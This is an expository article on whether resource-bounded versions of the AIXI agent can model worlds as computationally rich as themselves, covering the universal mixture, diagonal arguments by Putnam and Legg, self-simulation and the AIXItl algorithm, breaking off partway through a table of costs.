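# Whether resource-bounded versions of AIXI can model worlds as computationally rich as themselves

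## AIXI and what it means for an agent to be larger than its world

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. An agent is anything that takes actions and receives observations and rewards in return. AIXI chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, averaged over every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. The definition assumes unlimited computing power, and no computer can run it. AIXI therefore requires more computation than any environment it considers.

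Researchers have since proposed versions of AIXI with limited resources. AIXItl caps the length and running time of the policies it compares. Other agents and predictors use speed priors, which favour hypotheses that run fast, and Monte Carlo AIXI replaces exact calculation with sampling. The question is whether any of these can model a world that takes as much computing as the agent itself, or whether each, like AIXI, takes more computing than any world it can model.

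### Actions, percepts and the universal mixture

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) models the agent and its environment as two Turing machines, the standard idealisation of a computer. In each cycle, the agent writes an action, the environment reads it and writes a percept, and the agent reads the percept. Each percept consists of an observation and a reward. In chess, the actions are moves, and the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The agent's policy is the rule that turns the history into the next action. The environment is the program, or the probability distribution, that turns the history and the latest action into the next percept.

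The two machines share the tapes that carry actions and percepts, but each has a work tape that the other cannot access. The agent is therefore outside its environment, and nothing that happens in the environment can rewrite the agent's program or take away its memory.

An agent that knew its environment would only have to plan. AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it starts from a hypothesis class, the set of environments to which it gives positive prior weight. It then predicts with a weighted sum of them all, the universal mixture ξ:

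$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu \in C} w_\nu\, \nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

Here $C$ is the hypothesis class, $\nu$ is one environment in it, and $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ is the probability that $\nu$ produces the percepts $e_1$ to $e_t$ when the agent takes the actions $a_1$ to $a_t$. The prior weight $w_\nu$ is $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length in bits of the program for $\nu$, so each extra bit halves the weight. Ray Solomonoff built the same kind of mixture in the 1960s for prediction without actions.

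### Why the mixture's predictions converge

Every term in the sum is zero or positive, so the sum is at least as large as the term for any single environment $\mu$. This gives $\xi \geq w_\mu\, \mu$ on every possible history. This property is called dominance. A mixture dominates a hypothesis if it assigns every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the hypothesis assigns.

Dominance limits how often the mixture can predict badly on a sequence that a short program generates. Suppose a 100-bit program generates a sequence of bits. By dominance, the mixture assigns every initial stretch of that sequence a probability of at least $2^{-100}$. That probability is the product of the mixture's successive predictions, one for each bit. Whenever the mixture assigns the true next bit a probability of one half or less, the product shrinks by at least half. This can therefore happen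 at most 100 times, even if the sequence runs forever.

For random sequences, Hutter reports Solomonoff's version of the bound. Let $\mu$ be the true distribution and $K(\mu)$ the length of the shortest program for it. The expected squared difference between the mixture's probability for the next bit and the true probability, summed over all time steps, is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$, up to an additive constant. Because the sum is finite, its terms must shrink towards zero, so the predictions approach the true probabilities.

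*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) restates a more general theorem, which Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962. For any countable class of distributions with positive weights, if the true distribution belongs to the class, the mixture's forecasts of the entire future converge to the correct ones with probability one. The theorem also holds for agents that act, whatever policy they follow, but only for the consequences of what they do, so an agent that never opens a door may stay wrong forever about what is behind it.

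AIXI's prior can make it act poorly even when its predictions are accurate. Meulemans and colleagues describe the "dogmatic prior", which gives a high initial probability to an environment where the agent never receives reward again if it departs from some fixed policy. As long as that policy earns a tolerable reward, AIXI sticks to it and never learns that it could have departed without losing all future reward.

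All these convergence results require the learning problem to be realizable, meaning that the true environment is one of the terms in the sum. Even without realizability, the inequality $\xi \geq w_\nu\, \nu$ holds on every history, whatever produced it, so the mixture still predicts almost as well as the best hypothesis in its class. Its cumulative loss, in bits, exceeds that of hypothesis $\nu$ by at most $\log_2(1/w_\nu)$. But the best hypothesis may be a poor one. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, whose essay *Embedded Agency* (2019) is the best-known statement of the size problem, point out that the agent's beliefs can also swing back and forth forever, its probabilities can be badly calibrated, and its estimates of hidden quantities can be arbitrarily far off.

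### The action rule

AIXI joins this mixture to exhaustive planning. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the rule in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The current cycle is $k$ and the agent's last cycle is $m$. The action, observation and reward of cycle $i$ are $a_i$, $o_i$ and $r_i$. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. The program $q$ runs on $U$ and represents an environment, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits.

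The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds the weights of all programs that would output exactly the percepts $o_1 r_1$ to $o_m r_m$ if the agent took the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. Those percepts include the ones AIXI has already received, so the sum excludes any program that contradicts them. AIXI learns only by this elimination. The square bracket is the total reward still to come. The alternating maxima and sums describe how AIXI plans. It averages over the percepts that might come next, assumes that it will pick the best action in reply, averages again, and so on to the end of its life. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the first action of the best such plan. Random environments need no separate treatment, because a noisy environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

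### Why AIXI lies outside its own hypothesis class

The last sum makes AIXI uncomputable because it runs over infinitely many programs, some of which never finish, and no general method can identify them. There are degrees of uncomputability, however. A function is lower semicomputable if some program can produce increasingly better lower bounds that converge to its value. A function is limit-computable if some program produces answers that converge to the right one, possibly moving up and down on the way, without any signal of when they have arrived. Every lower semicomputable function is limit-computable, but the converse is false.

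AIXI's hypothesis class contains all lower semicomputable environments. The mixture ξ is itself in that class, as Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *On the Computability of AIXI*. One can approximate ξ from below by running more programs for longer and adding each program's weight when its output appears, so the total never decreases. If AIXI consisted only of ξ, the agent would be in its own hypothesis class.

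Using ξ is harder than approximating it from below. To predict the next percept, AIXI needs a conditional probability, which is one such sum divided by another, and lower bounds on the numerator and denominator don't give a lower bound on the ratio. For Solomonoff's mixture, the conditional is only limit-computable. To act, AIXI must then compare the values of different actions. If two actions have exactly the same value, the order of their approximations can keep switching forever, so that the choice never settles.

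In 2012 Hutter described AIXI's actions as limit-computable, a claim he and Leike later qualified. They found a limit-computable version only by allowing the agent to choose actions within a small margin ε of the best. For an agent with an infinite lifetime, they also had to change how AIXI values future rewards, because under the original definition some choices of universal machine make even the ε-optimal agent harder than limit-computable. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), treats limit-computability as the minimum requirement for an ideal agent, because an ordinary computer cannot approximate an agent that fails to meet it.

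Leike and Hutter give a short proof that AIXI is uncomputable for every universal machine. Suppose a computable policy were optimal for the mixture ξ. Then one could write an environment μ that runs a copy of this policy, gives reward 0 for as long as the agent does what the copy does, and gives reward 1 forever after the first departure. Since the policy is computable, so is μ, and μ therefore has some positive weight $w_\mu$ in the mixture. An agent that follows the policy in μ always receives reward 0, so by the convergence theorem its expected reward tends to 0 and eventually falls below $w_\mu$. But μ has predicted every percept correctly, so its weight is still at least $w_\mu$, and departing in μ gives the maximum reward. The expected reward for departing is therefore at least $w_\mu$, which is more than the expected reward for following the policy and contradicts the assumption that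 the policy is optimal.

AIXI's model class contains only lower semicomputable environments, so it excludes any environment that contains a second AIXI and shows its moves. AIXI's choices are deterministic, so if its policy were lower semicomputable, one could compute each action by raising the lower bounds on the action probabilities until one of them passed one half. Since AIXI is not computable, its policy cannot be lower semicomputable, and neither can an environment that shows its moves. Meulemans and colleagues conclude that the first AIXI gives such an environment no weight, so no guarantee that assumes realizability applies. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, had used the same example, a game in which AIXI's opponent is another AIXI, and added that an agent in the real world cannot be more powerful than the environment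 it sits in.

### The charge that rational agents must be oversized

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold the whole game in his head, with Emmy, who is part of the world she is trying to change. They call agents like Alexei dualistic and argue that the standard theories of rationality require them to be larger than their environment. AIXI is an agent of this kind. Such an agent can hold an exact model of its environment and think through the consequences of every possible course of action. If it is unsure which environment it faces, it can hold all the candidates in its head at once. Emmy can't do any of this straightforwardly, because an exact model of her world would have to include an exact model of her.

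One objection to AIXI is that it defines rationality only by constructing an agent far larger than the environment it has to learn about. This objection does not depend on physics being uncomputable. On this view, a computable version of AIXI would be no improvement if it also had to be far larger than its hypotheses.

An agent can be larger than its world in some senses but not others. AIXI is larger than its hypotheses in level of computability, because they are lower semicomputable and it is not. When the agent and its environments are all programs that halt, they do not differ in level of computability, so the agent is not larger in this sense.

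Program length behaves differently. AIXI's definition fits on one line, while its hypothesis class includes programs of every length, so nearly all of its hypotheses are longer than it is. The same can be true of a bounded agent that runs all programs of up to $l$ bits for $t$ steps each. Its code needs a fixed set of instructions plus the numbers $l$ and $t$, so it can be much shorter than $l$ bits if those numbers are easy to state. Even so, an agent that is shorter than most of its hypotheses may be unable to appear in any of them.

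In that case its runtime excludes it. There are about $2^l$ programs of up to $l$ bits, so running them all one after another takes on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps, the same order Hutter gives for AIXItl. With $l = 100$ the agent needs roughly $10^{30}$ times as long as any single program it runs. The difference between length and runtime also weakens one part of the charge. *Embedded World-Models*, a version of the essay that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as a post, concedes that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and the initial conditions and still be able to work out their consequences only very roughly. Such an agent would have the right program but not enough time to run it. A Bayesian learner can't use such a hypothesis, because it can't reweigh it without knowing what it predicted.

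### Larger than the hypotheses, or larger than the world

Two comparisons are also easy to confuse. The first is between the agent and the environments in its hypothesis class. A size asymmetry exists when the agent needs more computing power than any of those environments. This asymmetry depends on how the agent is built, so it holds wherever the agent is placed. The second comparison is between the agent and its world, the actual environment it is in, and the answer changes with the situation. A large computer playing noughts and crosses is larger than both its hypotheses and its world, and this causes no problem.

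An agent that runs inside its world can't be larger than that world. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) formalizes this by treating the environment as a computation that simulates the agent along with everything else, so the environment's steps carry out each of the agent's steps. The world takes at least as much computing as the agent, and the agent takes more than any of its hypotheses, so the world is not among the hypotheses and the problem is not realizable.

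Removing the size asymmetry would block that argument. Removing it is necessary for an embedded agent to have the true world among its hypotheses, but far from sufficient, since the world may contain a great deal besides the agent.

### The closure test

This suggests testing whether each bounded version of AIXI belongs to the hypothesis class $C$ it is built from, meaning that $C$ contains environments that run a copy of the agent, for instance as an opponent. If it does, the class has closure. If not, the remaining questions are how far the agent exceeds the class and which guarantee it loses.

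A class of policies can be closed, meaning that it contains the best response of a Bayesian player who believes the opponent's policy is in the class, at least if the class is small. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. The class consists of the policies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on, together with the policy that starts defecting only if the opponent does. A Bayesian player facing one of these policies does best to cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect for good. Whatever the player's prior over the class, this behaviour is also in the class. Adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies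 the opponent's last move, breaks closure because the best response to the enlarged class is no longer in it. Tit-for-tat is a very simple program, so closure can fail even when every policy in the class is computable, and Leike and colleagues regard such failure as typical.

The effect of falling outside the class is harder to determine. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied a variant of AIXI that uses a single mixture to predict both its own actions and its percepts. Because the agent's actions come from a process outside the class, they allowed for the worst possible actions. They considered a very simple environment that returns each action as the next percept, and proved that on some sequences of actions the mixture never settles on predicting this echo. The bounded-loss guarantee still holds, but it doesn't rule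 out this failure because it covers actions and percepts together, so unexpectedly good predictions of the actions can offset endless mistakes about the percepts.

Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent's own policy would ever produce such a sequence, and a standard rescaling of the mixture's probabilities restores learning in deterministic environments. They show only that the proof of convergence no longer applies and that at least one simple guarantee it provided can fail.

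AIXI fails the closure test because it is harder to compute than any world in its model class. It therefore loses the guarantee that its predictions will converge in a world that contains its equal. One known repair is to enlarge the class to include the agent by adding reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. The repaired agent still needs unlimited computing power. For agents with limited computing power, how far the agent exceeds the worlds it can model has to be measured in computation steps.

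## Proofs that a deterministic predictor cannot belong to the class it learns

A bounded agent and the worlds it considers are all programs, so one can compare them by counting steps. A short argument sets a minimum size for the agent. For any deterministic predictor, one can write a program that runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of its guess. That program is a world in which the predictor is always wrong, and it takes barely more computing than the predictor.

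### An adversary for every predictor

A predictor is a program that reads the bits so far and returns a guess for the next one. It is deterministic if the same history always produces the same guess. Write $p(x_{1:n})$ for the guess that predictor $p$ makes after the bits $x_1$ to $x_n$. The adversarial sequence for $p$ is

$$x_{n+1} = 1 - p(x_{1:n})$$

A program can generate the sequence by running $p$ on the bits so far, starting with the empty history, and outputting the opposite of $p$'s guess each time. The predictor therefore gets every bit wrong. More data doesn't help, because whatever $p$ learns from the data can only change its guess, and the next bit will be the opposite of that guess too.

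One example is the rule that predicts whichever bit has been more frequent so far, and predicts 0 after a tie. Each bit of the adversarial sequence is the opposite of the rule's prediction. The empty history is a tie, so the rule predicts 0 and the sequence starts with 1. Now 1 is ahead, so the rule predicts 1 and the next bit is 0. That makes another tie, so the sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. A program with a single bit of memory could generate it, so a world that a predictor always gets wrong can be much simpler than the predictor.

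The rule could be patched to predict further alternation whenever it has seen at least two bits and they have alternated from the start, and to follow the majority otherwise. The new adversarial sequence begins 1, 0, 0, 1. By then the alternation has broken and the count is tied, so the rule follows the majority again and gets every later bit wrong as the sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever. A cleverer patch would handle this sequence too, but the patched rule would still be a deterministic program with an adversarial sequence of its own.

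### What the adversarial sequence costs

Let $T(n)$ be the number of steps $p$ takes to make a prediction after $n$ bits. The program that generates the adversarial sequence stores the history, runs $p$, flips one bit and writes it down. Its first $N$ bits therefore take

$$\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} T(n) + cN$$

steps, where $c$ is the small fixed cost of the flip and the bookkeeping. The sum on the left is what $p$ itself spends on predicting those $N$ bits. If $p$ takes $1{,}000n$ steps per prediction, it spends about 500 million steps on the first 1,000 bits, and the flips add a few thousand. Every computable deterministic predictor thus fails completely in some world that is barely more expensive than itself.

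Suppose a class of worlds contains every sequence that some program can generate in at most $t$ steps per bit. A predictor that learns this class must sometimes take more than $t - c$ steps, because otherwise the class would contain the predictor's adversarial sequence, which it doesn't learn.

The same result holds for looser time limits. If $T(n)$ is at most polynomial in $n$, then $p$ and the program for its adversarial sequence both run in polynomial time. Therefore, no deterministic polynomial-time predictor can learn every polynomial-time sequence. Speed priors do learn these sequences, so no polynomial-time program can compute these priors, as Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) proved in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*.

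Many predictors, including universal mixtures, return a probability instead of a guess. The adversary then outputs the bit with the lower predicted probability, so the true bit never gets a probability above one half. A computable mixture with this adversary among its hypotheses would, by dominance, give the true bit a probability of one half or less only finitely often. But it does so at every step of the adversarial sequence, so the adversary cannot be among its hypotheses.

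### Putnam's challenge to Carnap

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the argument in 1963 as an attack on the inductive logic of Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formula for how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Putnam treated such a formula as the design for a learning machine, as Sterkenburg (2018) recounts in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*. He required the machine to be computable and to detect every computable pattern eventually, meaning that after enough confirming cases it would always give the next case a probability above one half. The adversarial sequence shows that no machine can meet both requirements.

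Putnam's example of a pattern was a sequence in which the prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously, and that he meant to cover only laws of finite span, in which each item depends on a fixed number of items just before it. In effect, Carnap chose a smaller hypothesis class. Bounded versions of AIXI also use a smaller class, because they limit program length or running time.

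Putnam thought that scientists could do better than any such formula. They accept the first proposed theory that fits the data, drop it if it fails, and so arrive at the true theory as long as somebody proposes it. Sterkenburg argues that this method has no advantage over Carnap's. Once we specify which theories it will consider and in what order, it becomes a particular procedure, which has an adversarial sequence if it is computable. If we instead leave the supply of theories open, a Bayesian can leave the list of hypotheses open too.

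The statistician A. P. Dawid made a related point in 1985 about systems that forecast probabilities. According to the summary in Legg (2006), *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, every such system is miscalibrated on some sequences, meaning that its stated probabilities don't match the observed frequencies. In one such sequence, a 0 follows every time the system gives 1 a probability above one half. The sequence that defeats a computable forecaster is itself computable, so Dawid's conclusion holds whether or not nature is computable. Mark Schervish had raised that issue in a comment on Dawid's work, quoted in Sterkenburg (2026), *Solomonoff Induction*, where he joked that nature, as far as he knew, did not share statisticians' computability restrictions.

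Sterkenburg gives a short proof that the problem returns when one uses Solomonoff's mixture to predict, even though the mixture is lower semicomputable and belongs to its own hypothesis class. Suppose some program could approximate the mixture's conditional probabilities from below. A second program could then output 1s until the approximation shows that the mixture gives another 1 a probability above one half. This must happen eventually, because "1 forever" is a computable sequence and the mixture learns it. The second program then outputs a 0, goes back to 1s until the approximation passes one half again, and repeats.

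The resulting sequence is computable, yet the mixture favours the wrong bit infinitely often. This contradicts the fact that the mixture learns every computable sequence, so its conditional probabilities cannot be lower semicomputable. More powerful, uncomputable predictors have the same limitation, because versions of these proofs apply at every higher level of computability. Stopping the approximation early by a computable rule only produces a computable predictor, which fails on its own adversarial sequence.

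The conflict is worse for hypotheses in a richer language than sequences of bits. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, studied probabilities for sentences of arithmetic. If every arithmetical truth must have probability 1, no program can compute the probabilities, and no formula of arithmetic can even define them. Mercier and colleagues then replaced truth with provability, which allows probabilities that arithmetic can define but that are still uncomputable.

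### Legg's theorem on program length

The program for an adversarial sequence consists of the predictor and a fixed number of extra instructions. Legg used this to prove that a predictor must be at least about $n$ bits long if it learns every sequence that a program of up to $n$ bits can generate. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many errors on it.

The predictor doesn't learn its own adversarial sequence, so no program of $n$ bits or fewer can generate that sequence. But a program only $c$ bits longer than the predictor does generate it, so the predictor must be longer than $n - c$ bits.

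Legg showed that this bound is nearly exact by constructing a predictor only slightly longer than $n$ bits. Its code includes the number $h$ of programs of up to $n$ bits that produce output forever. Before each prediction, it runs all programs of up to $n$ bits in parallel until $h$ of them have produced enough output, then follows one that agrees with the history. The predictor uses $h$ to determine when to stop waiting for the other programs, and $h$ has to be in the code because no general method can compute it.

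Legg's theorem covers sequences with no limit on running time, so it is consistent with the earlier observation that a bounded agent can be much shorter than most of its hypotheses. When running time is limited, a short predictor is enough, and Legg describes one of fixed length that learns every sequence that some program can generate, reaching the $n$th bit in fewer than $2^n$ steps. After seeing $n$ bits, the predictor runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps and uses the next bit from the first program, in a fixed order, that fits the history. A single prediction takes around $2^{2n+2}$ steps, which is about $5 \times 10^{30}$ after 50 bits.

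Length and time can also be limited together, as in the class of sequences generated by programs of up to $l$ bits that take at most $t$ steps per output bit. If a predictor stays within both limits, with a little room for the flip, its adversarial sequence is in the class. To learn the class, a predictor must therefore reach or exceed at least one of the limits, give or take a constant. A predictor that tries every program has short code, so it must take about $t$ steps or more per output bit.

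Legg points out that the argument also works for memory and other resources, as long as flipping a bit uses little of the resource being measured. It also covers agents that act, because an agent has to predict which actions will bring reward.

### The time hierarchy theorem

Complexity theorists use the same idea to prove that Turing machines can solve more problems when they have more time. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns first proved this result, the time hierarchy theorem, in 1965. In the usual version, for any suitable time limit $f(n)$ on inputs of length $n$, there is a yes-or-no problem that some machine solves in about $f(n) \log f(n)$ steps but no machine solves in a time that grows more slowly than $f(n)$.

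One can construct such a problem by building a machine that takes a program's code as input, runs the program on that code for a limited number of steps, and returns the opposite of the program's answer. Any program that finishes within the limit gives a different answer from this machine on at least its own code.

The adversarial sequence defeats a single predictor, whose code is built into the generator, so generating each bit takes only a constant amount of extra computation. The machine in the hierarchy theorem defeats every sufficiently fast program, so it must be able to simulate any program while counting steps. On a Turing machine, this accounts for the factor of $\log f(n)$, but on some other models of computation a constant factor is enough.

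Both arguments show that, apart from small overheads, a predictor can't be faster than all the worlds it learns. They don't imply that it must be exponentially slower. The factor of $2^l$ comes from trying every program, and the diagonal argument doesn't show that trying every program is necessary.

### A program can contain its own description

A common explanation of the size problem is that an agent's model of the world must include a model of the agent, which would have to be as big as the agent itself. If "big" refers to length, this is no obstacle. Consider this instruction:

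Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction prints all of it. The text in quotation marks is only about half as long as the instruction, but it is enough to reconstruct the whole. A program can likewise reconstruct its own code and then compute with it. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in his second recursion theorem that, for any computable procedure that takes a program's code and some other input, there is a program that carries out the procedure on its own code and that input. A model of the agent also doesn't have to use the agent's actual code. Any program that behaves identically will do, and it may be much shorter.

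Running time prevents a program from simulating its own entire finite run step by step and then using the result. The simulation would take at least as many steps as the whole run, and using the result would take at least one more.

### Computers that simulate their own universe

Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, studied both sides of this for a computer inside the universe it simulates. His model universe consists of a computer with expandable memory and an environment with finitely many states. If the environment starts in state $w_0$ and the computer starts with program $n_0$, a computable function $g(\Delta t, w_0, n_0)$ gives the state of the whole universe at time $\Delta t$. By the recursion theorem, there is a program $n^*$ such that

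$$\varphi_{n^*}(w_0) = g(\Delta t, w_0, n^*)$$

where $\varphi_{n^*}(w_0)$ is the output of $n^*$ on input $w_0$. A computer that starts with $n^*$ will eventually stop with a full description of the universe at time $\Delta t$ in its memory, including its own state at that time. This works for every initial state of the environment, and for each $\Delta t$ there is such a program.

Wolpert shows that the apparent infinite regress, in which the simulated computer simulates another computer and so on, causes no contradiction because the simulation always finishes after the moment it describes. If it finished by time $\Delta t$, the computer's memory at $\Delta t$ would consist of its output, which describes both the environment and the computer's memory at $\Delta t$. The memory would then be longer than itself, because it would contain a complete copy of itself and a description of the environment.

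Self-simulation of this kind can be almost trivial. In one of Wolpert's examples, the computer records the initial state of the environment and then only counts until $\Delta t$. Afterwards it calculates the environment's state at $\Delta t$. It can easily describe its own state at that time, since it had only been counting. In another example, the computer repeats this process without stopping, and by the end of each stage it has calculated the state of the universe at the end of the previous stage. Such a computer has an exact model of the world that contains it, but can't use it to predict what will happen next.

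A program's output can sometimes be predicted without simulating the program. If a program always outputs 0, for example, its output is obvious from its code. The limit on self-simulation therefore doesn't rule out prediction by shortcut. A shortcut still fails on the adversarial sequence, because each bit is set to the opposite of the predictor's guess, however the predictor computed it.

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) proved similar results for any physical device that observes, predicts or remembers parts of its own universe. The results hold under any laws of physics and for any amount of computing power, even for a device that could solve uncomputable problems. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) includes a simple case in which the device has to state the opposite of its own answer, which it cannot do even if it answers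 after the event. The paper also proves that two devices can't both infer each other if every setting of one is compatible with every setting of the other.

### Copies that do not flip, and predictors that toss coins

A world can run a copy of a predictor without defeating it. If the world outputs the copy's guess unchanged, the predictor is right every time. For the majority rule, that world outputs 0 forever. To defeat the predictor, the world has to reverse the guess. *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation* (Ord and Kieu, 2003) makes the general point that a diagonal argument leads to a contradiction only if a type of machine can compute its own diagonal function, which here means running the predictor and reversing its guess. A hypothesis class that could run the predictor but not reverse its guess would escape the argument. But reversing a bit is one of the simplest operations, so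 almost any rich class of programs can do both.

The argument also assumes that the predictor's code and the history determine its guess. If a predictor tosses a fair coin for each guess, an adversary that runs its code learns only the probability of each guess. As long as the adversary can't see the toss in advance, the predictor will be right half the time on average, whatever the sequence. Randomising can't guarantee better accuracy than this. Legg describes an adversary that simulates a randomised predictor to estimate its probabilities, then outputs the less likely bit. The predictor's chance of being right is then never significantly above one half.

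Being right half the time does not count as learning, because tossing a coin achieves that even on an endless run of 1s. But it may be the best a predictor can do against an opponent of equal ability. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, and neither player can guarantee more than an even chance of winning. The diagonal argument does not rule out predictors that answer at random, so reflective oracles, which may answer at random in borderline cases, can be used to build hypothesis classes that contain their own predictors.

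## What AIXItl limits and what it costs to run

Hutter described two ways to limit AIXI's resources in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, the 2000 paper that introduced AIXI. The first limits the environments, so that the agent plans with a mixture of only short, fast programs. The second, now called AIXItl, limits the policies that the agent compares. The two are easy to confuse because both use $l$ for a limit on program length and $t$ for a limit on running time, but they leave out different worlds.

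### A mixture of fast environments

The time-limited mixture is

$$\xi^{tl}(e_{1:n}\,\|\,a_{1:n}) = \sum_{\rho\,:\;\ell(\rho)\,\le\, l,\;\; t(\rho)\,\le\, t} 2^{-\ell(\rho)}\,\rho(e_{1:n}\,\|\,a_{1:n})$$

where $\rho$ runs over all environments whose programs are at most $l$ bits long and take at most $t$ steps. The sum is finite and every program in it stops, so a computer can calculate it. It dominates every environment within the limits, for the same reason that AIXI's mixture dominates every environment in its own class. As $t$ and $l$ grow without bound, it turns into AIXI's mixture.

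Hutter expected many practical problems to fit within such limits. A sequence worth predicting is often easy to calculate once one knows the rule, and so is a function the agent has to minimize. He was less sure about strategic games, where the environment includes an opponent whose moves may be hard to calculate, and about physical environments such as the chemistry of biomolecules.

To choose an action, the agent has to run about $2^l$ programs, and it has to do so for every future it considers. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible actions, $|\mathcal{E}|$ possible percepts and a plan that extends $h$ cycles ahead, Hutter puts the computing time per cycle at the order of

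$$\big(|\mathcal{A}|\cdot|\mathcal{E}|\big)^h \cdot 2^l \cdot t$$

Suppose $l$ is 30 and $t$ is one million, and the agent has two actions, two percepts and a horizon of ten cycles. There are $4^{10}$ futures, about a million, and $2^{30}$ programs, about a billion, so choosing one action takes around $10^{21}$ steps. A computer that performs a billion steps per second could run any one environment within its limit in a millisecond, but would need about 36,000 years to choose the action.

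Only the factor $2^l$ comes from not knowing the environment. An agent that knew its environment and planned by brute force would still have to go through all the futures, so its running time would include the other two factors. Hutter points out that this makes the comparison rather unimpressive. By this comparison, the agent can match any chess player that searches every continuation within time $t$, if it has $2^l$ times as long. But a player that searches every continuation in a reasonable time plays very poor chess. Good programs skip most continuations and reuse results from earlier moves, and the formula does not account for either.

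This agent does run longer than every environment it considers. An environment containing a copy of the agent as an opponent would take far more than $t$ steps per cycle, so the sum would not include it. The agent therefore fails the closure test by a factor of at least $2^l$.

### Limiting policies instead

For AIXItl, Hutter first assumed that some program of $l$ bits could act intelligently using $t$ steps per cycle. He then asked whether one could construct an agent at least as good as every program within those limits, without knowing which of them acts intelligently.

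Ideally this agent would also need only $t$ steps. Hutter thought that such an agent might not exist, because no measure computable within time $t$ dominates all the others. The adversarial sequence supports his view for prediction. If a predictor finishes even a few steps before its limit, it gets every bit of the adversarial sequence wrong, while another predictor with the same limit can get every bit right.

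Only finitely many programs have $l$ bits or fewer, so one of them must still have the highest average reward at the start. But Hutter wanted an agent that does at least as well as any of them after every possible history, and different programs may be best after different histories.

Hutter settled for an agent that takes about $2^l \cdot t$ steps. It runs all the policies within the limits and follows whichever is best at the moment. Hutter compares this to monkeys typing at random until one of them produces Shakespeare. Although producing the text is easy in principle, it is hard to select the right monkey with an algorithm. In his course *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter notes that selecting it by hand would be cheating, because the selector would supply the intelligence.

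### Ratings that never exceed the truth

The natural measure of a policy $p$ is the reward it would earn from now on, averaged over all environments that fit the history so far:

$$V^{p\xi}_k(h) = \sum_{q\ \text{consistent with}\ h} 2^{-\ell(q)}\,\big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big]$$

Here $h$ is the history before cycle $k$, and $r_k$ to $r_m$ are the rewards that $p$ would receive in environment $q$. No program can calculate this value exactly, because $q$ ranges over all programs, with no limit on their length or running time.

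AIXItl gets around this by having each policy estimate its own value. In every cycle a policy outputs an action together with a number $w_k$, its self-rating. A bad policy could of course output an enormous number, so Hutter requires that a policy never overrate itself. He calls such a policy a valid approximation:

$$\mathrm{VA}(p) \iff w_k^p \le V^{p\xi}_k(h)\ \text{ for every cycle } k \text{ and every history } h$$

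A policy's estimate of its own value may be too low by any amount, but AIXItl admits the policy only if $\mathrm{VA}(p)$ has a proof of at most $l_P$ bits in a fixed formal system.

A policy can have a rating that never exceeds its true value, even though that value is uncomputable. If rewards are never negative, a program can approximate the value of the best policy from below, as it can the mixture ξ. If the program stops after a fixed number of steps, the lower bound reached is a safe rating for the action that goes with it. Hutter uses these cut-off approximations to show that policies whose ratings provably never exceed their true values can come arbitrarily close to the best possible value, given enough time. A policy can also check its rating in each cycle and output 0 whenever it has no justification for a higher number, which makes it easy to prove that the rating is never too high.

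The whole algorithm has nine steps:

1. Write out every string of $l_P$ bits, treat each one as a possible proof, and keep the policies $p$ for which a string proves $\mathrm{VA}(p)$.
2. Discard every policy longer than $l$ bits.
3. Change the remaining policies so that any policy that has not answered after $t$ steps in a cycle stops, with a rating of 0 and an arbitrary action.
4. Start the first cycle.
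5. Run all the policies on the history so far.
6. Select the policy with the highest rating.
7. Output that policy's action.
8. Receive the next percept.
9. Begin the next cycle and return to step 5.

AIXItl can switch policies every cycle, so a policy may have to continue a history that it would never have produced. Each policy therefore receives AIXItl's actual past actions as part of its input. The policies also keep their work tapes between cycles, so they can build on earlier calculations, which the agent based on $\xi^{tl}$ could not do.

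### What Hutter's theorem guarantees

Hutter proved that AIXItl is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any policy of at most $l$ bits and $t$ steps per cycle that has a proof of honest self-rating of at most $l_P$ bits. By this he means that after every history, AIXItl's rating is at least as high as that policy's. The theorem also gives three costs:

| | Order of magnitude |
|---|---|
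| Length of AIXItl's program | $\log(l \cdot t \cdot l_P)$ |
| Time to set up, once | $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ |
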